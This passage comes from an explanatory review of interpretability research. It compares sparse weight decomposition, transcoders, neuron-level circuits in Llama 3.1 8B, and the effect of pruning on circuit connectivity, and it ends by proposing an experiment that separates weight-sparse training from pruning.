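This creates a new set of units between the inputs and outputs of the matrix. For an input h, written as a row of numbers, unit i computes a weighted sum of the entries of h, with column i of A as the weights. It then multiplies row i of B by that sum and adds the result to the output. Because A and B are sparse, each unit depends on only some of the inputs and affects only some of the outputs.

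The product of two sparse matrices can represent patterns that pruning would destroy. For example, one new unit with 100 inputs and 100 outputs can exactly reproduce a 100 × 100 matrix of ones using 200 nonzero weights. Pruning the original matrix to 200 weights would delete 98% of its entries.

SWD chooses A and B to minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² on calibration data, with a limit on their total number of nonzero entries. SparseGPT is designed to reduce the same output error. SWD's algorithm alternates between the two factors, adjusting one while holding the other fixed, and repeatedly cuts each back to its allowed number of nonzero entries.

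#### Circuits within one matrix

Yan and colleagues first replaced the output matrix of one MLP layer in GPT-2 small. They compared SWD with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input through a few active features. At 50% sparsity, where A and B together have half as many nonzero weights as W, SWD needed 16,384 tokens of text to match the fidelity that a transcoder reached with about 2 million.

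They then ranked the new units by their estimated effect on a task and replaced the low-ranked ones with their average activations. On all four tasks, including IOI and the later-year task, SWD reached the same performance as the transcoders with fewer edges. With zero ablation on the later-year task, SWD at 75% sparsity needed 12,303 edges and a transcoder needed 184,320. However, this version of SWD reproduced the original model slightly less well than the transcoder.

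The same pattern held for one matrix in each of several Qwen models, the largest of which, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters. SWD needed 2,048 tokens of calibration text there, compared with 67 million or more for the transcoders. The test covers a single matrix while the rest of the model runs as usual, so it does not produce a circuit from the model's input to its output.

#### The dense-factor control

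Yan and colleagues tested whether SWD needs fewer edges because its factors are sparse or only because it splits the matrix into new units. They factorised the GPT-2 matrix in two other ways, by singular value decomposition and with randomly chosen units. Both methods reproduce the matrix exactly but have dense factors, and both needed more edges than SWD, so the sparsity of the factors does matter.

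The comparison favours SWD partly because it counts connections. Each dense unit has 3,840, one for each of the 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, while an average SWD unit at 50% sparsity has 1,536. A dense factorisation would therefore need 60% fewer units to match SWD's total. SWD's advantage was less consistent when Yan and colleagues counted units instead. It still did better in most cases, but the dense versions were competitive on IOI and at the easier targets on a task about code documentation. A unit with 1,536 connections is also still far too large to read in the way the string-closing circuit can be read.

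#### Replacing the whole model

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights, or about 68% sparsity. The combined errors brought the loss to 3.90. Finetuning the nonzero values on 16.4 million tokens reduced it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

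The two models' circuits were about the same size on the later-year and pronoun tasks. On IOI and the documentation task, removing the weight-sparse model's circuits did little or no harm to performance, whereas removing SWD's circuits did impair it. But this comparison is weak evidence about Gao and colleagues' approach. The weight-sparse model kept 32% of its weights instead of 0.1%, had no limit on its activations, and could use only MLP neurons in its circuits, although GPT-2's IOI circuit relies mainly on attention heads.

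Some SWD units seem to have recognisable meanings. Of six units important for the later-year task, four responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text, according to labels written by GPT-5.5. Yan and colleagues warn that a different calibration text or starting point could produce different units. A reader therefore cannot assume that the model really uses any particular set.

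### Small neuron circuits in dense models

Even dense models can have circuits with few neurons. Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness under mean ablation, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. These counts leave out attention.

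Earlier studies found neuron circuits much larger than SAE circuits for two reasons. First, many treated the channels of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, just after the nonlinear function, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they used a better estimate of each neuron's importance, which multiplies the change in the neuron's activation between two prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", by its effect on the answer in a simplified model whose nonlinear steps are held fixed.

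In a second test, they asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting just one neuron in the "say a capital" group changed most answers from the capital to the state.

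The number of connections between neurons remains a problem. For subject-verb agreement, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Moderate pruning would remove few of those edges. One neuron can affect another directly only if it writes to a residual channel that the other reads, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these channels. The table shows how many channels would connect an average pair of neurons in different layers if pruning removed weights independently.

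| Sparsity | Shared channels per pair | Pairs with a direct connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,096 | All |
| 50% | 1,024 | Practically all |
| 90% | 41 | Practically all |
| 99% | 0.4 | 34% |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Pruning half or even 90% of the weights changes the strength of the connections between neurons but leaves almost every pair connected. Most pairs lose their direct connection only at around 99% sparsity, and one-shot pruning ruins the model well before that point. Weight-sparse training produces working models at that sparsity. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this is the great advantage of weight-sparse training, because a reader can be sure that the missing interactions are absent.

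### Does training organise the computation around sparsity?

A plausible explanation for these results is that training can arrange a model's computation to suit sparse connections, while later pruning can only remove parts of a fixed arrangement. The evidence fits this explanation but does not establish it.

Some support comes from models trained with sparse activations instead of sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. They asked a language model to describe each neuron and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, and 50% for guessing.

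Korznikov and colleagues then trained a smaller dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. Nearly the same computation can therefore be easy or hard to read, depending on the training constraints. But the experiment shows how readable units become mixed, and pruning would have to separate mixed units into readable ones.

Other evidence suggests that a trained dense model may contain sparse structure in units other than its own neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson estimated that 2.4% of the virtual weights in their one-layer transformer provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has. They suspect that their choice of units explains the high count, since the same model can be dense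 in one set of units and sparse in another. SWD's success with new units gives this idea some support, and SWD did not change how the model was trained.

Several differences also confound the comparison between weight-sparse training and pruning. The readable models have far fewer nonzero weights than most pruned ones and more neurons for their ability, and they train under the sparsity limit for much longer than a pruned model spends in recovery. Zhang's image classifiers, whose circuits did not lose nodes after pruning, had only two passes of recovery training and never went beyond 90% sparsity. Gao and colleagues' models start out dense and usually reach their final sparsity halfway through training, so their method resembles gradual pruning that begins very early.

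An experiment could separate these differences by training small models with the same width, data, total training and final number of nonzero weights, at 99% sparsity or more:

- **Early sparsity:** the limit tightens from the start of training, as in Gao and colleagues' method.
- **Late gradual pruning:** the model first trains densely, then loses weights in small steps while training continues.
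- **Late one-step pruning:** the model trains densely, loses all the weights at once, and then retrains only the survivors.

A dense model with the same amount of training would be the control. The researchers would compare circuits at equal loss and faithfulness, counting both nodes and edges, and run the single-weight test on each model.

If early sparsity gave clearly smaller circuits than both gradual and one-step late pruning, the way training first organises the computation would matter. If late gradual pruning did as well as early sparsity, training could still reorganise a finished model's computation, and long recovery training might make pruned models readable. If even one-step pruning did as well, the number of remaining weights would matter more than when the others were removed.

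The experiment is feasible because Gao and colleagues have published their models and code for viewing the circuits. An easier first step could be to search for circuits in the Llama 2 7B model that BEST has already pruned to 99% sparsity, which nobody seems to have done.
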